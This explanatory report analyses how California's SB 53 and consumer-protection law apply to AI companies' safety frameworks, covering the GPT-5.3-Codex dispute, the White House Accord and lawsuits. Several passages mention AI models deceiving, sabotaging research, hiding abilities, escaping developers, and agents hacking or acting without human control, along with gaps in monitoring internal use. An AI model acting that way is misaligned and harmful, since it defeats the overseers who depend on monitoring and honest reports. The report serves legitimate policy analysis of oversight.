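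The split may not work as well as a company's lawyers hope. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which also fits the Preparedness Framework. No court has ruled on whether this makes both documents binding. The attorney general could argue that it does, especially since OpenAI says the documents "together describe" its practices. OpenAI could reply that the law requires one framework and that it has clearly identified which one.

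Anthropic likewise keeps its Frontier Compliance Framework separate from the RSP, which can go beyond or differ from the law's requirements. The compliance framework goes further on cyberattacks, for which the RSP had no threshold in 2026. But the RSP contains Anthropic's promises to delay development in some circumstances and to let the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve outside reviewers. If the state can enforce only the compliance framework, breaking one of those promises wouldn't by itself violate SB 53.

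Two months after publishing its compliance framework, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to remove the promise to pause. Keeping the two documents separate probably made little difference to that decision. If the RSP had been its legal framework, Anthropic could still have removed the promise by publishing the new text and a justification, and it published both anyway.

SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. If OpenAI claimed to follow its Preparedness Framework while ignoring it, the state could pursue the company for the false claim even if the framework were voluntary.

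### Did the release of GPT-5.3-Codex break the law?

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity, because OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had that capability.

The Midas Project argued that this classification meant OpenAI had to keep a promise in its Preparedness Framework to have special safeguards against misalignment. These are measures to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI had released the model without them. The accusation rested on the Preparedness Framework because the separate legal framework didn't exist yet.

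OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report published with the model, the company wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require these safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It thought GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

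Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

OpenAI's reading has a sensible purpose, since a model that is good at hacking but can't pursue a plan for long is less able to sabotage a company or escape from it. But the system card also contains some evidence against OpenAI. The company admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. It also acknowledged that its system for monitoring the model's internal use wouldn't be adequate for the formal safeguards report, which it said the framework didn't require.

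OpenAI also treated the two conditions differently. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule that out, but it concluded from imperfect tests and expert judgement that the model lacked the relevant autonomy. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, the safeguards might have been triggered even on its own reading.

The outcome of a lawsuit would depend mainly on what the framework required. SB 53 protects reasonable statements made in good faith, but not a failure to follow the framework. So an honest misreading might excuse what OpenAI said about its compliance without excusing the release itself. If a court read the framework as the Midas Project does, OpenAI would probably have violated it. If the court found the text ambiguous, it might well hesitate to penalise the company for choosing the narrower meaning.

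OpenAI promised to clarify the wording in a future version of the Preparedness Framework, but had not published one by September. The legal framework it introduced in May covers less of its internal use, which makes a similar accusation harder to bring, whether or not OpenAI intended that.

California's attorney general had not publicly brought a case over the release by mid-November. His office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), which announced the office's subpoena to OpenAI, said the office was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law more generally. No court has therefore decided yet when a company has broken its own framework under SB 53.

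### A promise to the White House

On 29 September 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is a "joint commitment" to robust internal controls, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. It also calls for an outside auditor and a board committee at each company.

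On paper, the Accord goes further than SB 53 because it calls for an outside auditor. But it is voluntary, and nobody can sue a company for breaking it. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* describes it as a promise to "self-police". A company that ignored it would risk bad publicity and perhaps the president's displeasure.

The Accord's clearest result so far is OpenAI's programme of embedded assessments, but Altman had promised embedded evaluators before the Accord, which may therefore have had only a small influence.

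The Accord hasn't stopped officials from investigating. In the same week, California served its subpoena on OpenAI, and reports described a probable escalation of a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry into several AI developers (Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

A federal law would be a more serious threat to state enforcement. Congress could override SB 53, which the voluntary Accord can't do, and President Trump has opposed state regulation of AI safety. If Congress overrode SB 53 without creating an equivalent duty, companies' published frameworks could again be mostly voluntary.

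### When is a broken safety promise deceptive?

Consumer-protection law can apply to some promises that no AI law covers. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and states have similar laws. A company can therefore break the law with a voluntary statement, generally if the statement is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decisions.

Courts have applied this idea to statements about a company's conduct as well as its products. In the 1990s, activists accused Nike of mistreating workers in its suppliers' factories. Nike defended itself in press releases and letters, and a Californian named Marc Kasky sued, claiming that these statements were false. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court ruled that the state's laws against false advertising could apply to such statements. The parties settled before any court decided whether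 Nike's statements were true.

The FTC's 2017 case against Uber is closer to the dispute over the Hugging Face attack. Uber had told the public that it closely monitored employees' access to customers' personal data. The FTC alleged that Uber stopped using its automated monitoring system less than a year after introducing it, and Uber settled. California similarly claims that OpenAI promised constant oversight of its tests and failed to provide it.

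A promise about the future can also be deceptive. The online shop Toysmart promised never to share its customers' information, then tried to sell it when the business failed in 2000, and the FTC sued. In 2004 the FTC also took action against Gateway Learning, an education company that rented out customers' data after promising not to. Gateway later changed its privacy policy, and the FTC objected that it applied the new policy to data people had provided under the old one.

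The Gateway case suggests that amending a promise doesn't always free a company from it. But Gateway's customers had given up their data in return for the promise, while the public gave Anthropic nothing comparable for its promise to pause. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of that promise might have a better complaint, though consumer law mainly protects customers.

Courts are also reluctant to treat general statements of values as guarantees. When Hewlett-Packard's chief executive broke the company's ethics rules, investors argued that its published ethics code had misled them. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected the claim because such a code is "inherently aspirational". A judge could take the same view of a promise to develop AI responsibly. But a claim that a company monitors every test, or has set aside 20% of its computing power, is specific enough to be false.

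Consumer law gives companies another reason to keep their safety statements vague, because less specific statements could reduce their legal risk even if their conduct stayed the same. The law therefore works best against companies that want the commercial benefits of sounding safe, because they need to make claims specific enough for people to believe.

Several states are now testing how far these laws apply to AI companies. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleging that they launched ChatGPT using deceptive practices and disregarded safety warnings (Faegre Drinker (2026)). Florida's attorney general later sought a temporary order to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight. By November, at least eight states had sued over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users, according to the Associated Press. Those cases mostly concern ChatGPT's effects, so they may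 reveal little about whether a company must follow its safety framework.

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is more relevant, because it concerns what OpenAI told the public about its testing. The complaint's title page doesn't list SB 53, but the unfair competition law has some advantages for the state. It can cover unintentionally misleading statements, whereas SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. It also covers harm far below SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. But its penalties are much smaller. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. At that rate, it would take 400 violations by one defendant to reach SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

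Private groups are trying to use the same law. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the July attack and other incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. The groups want a court order rather than money.

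Private plaintiffs such as these groups can sue under the unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property because of the conduct they challenge. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court decided that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to respond to a threat to its mission, as long as it didn't do so just to bring the lawsuit. If the groups can meet that test, AI companies could face lawsuits even when the attorney general has other priorities.
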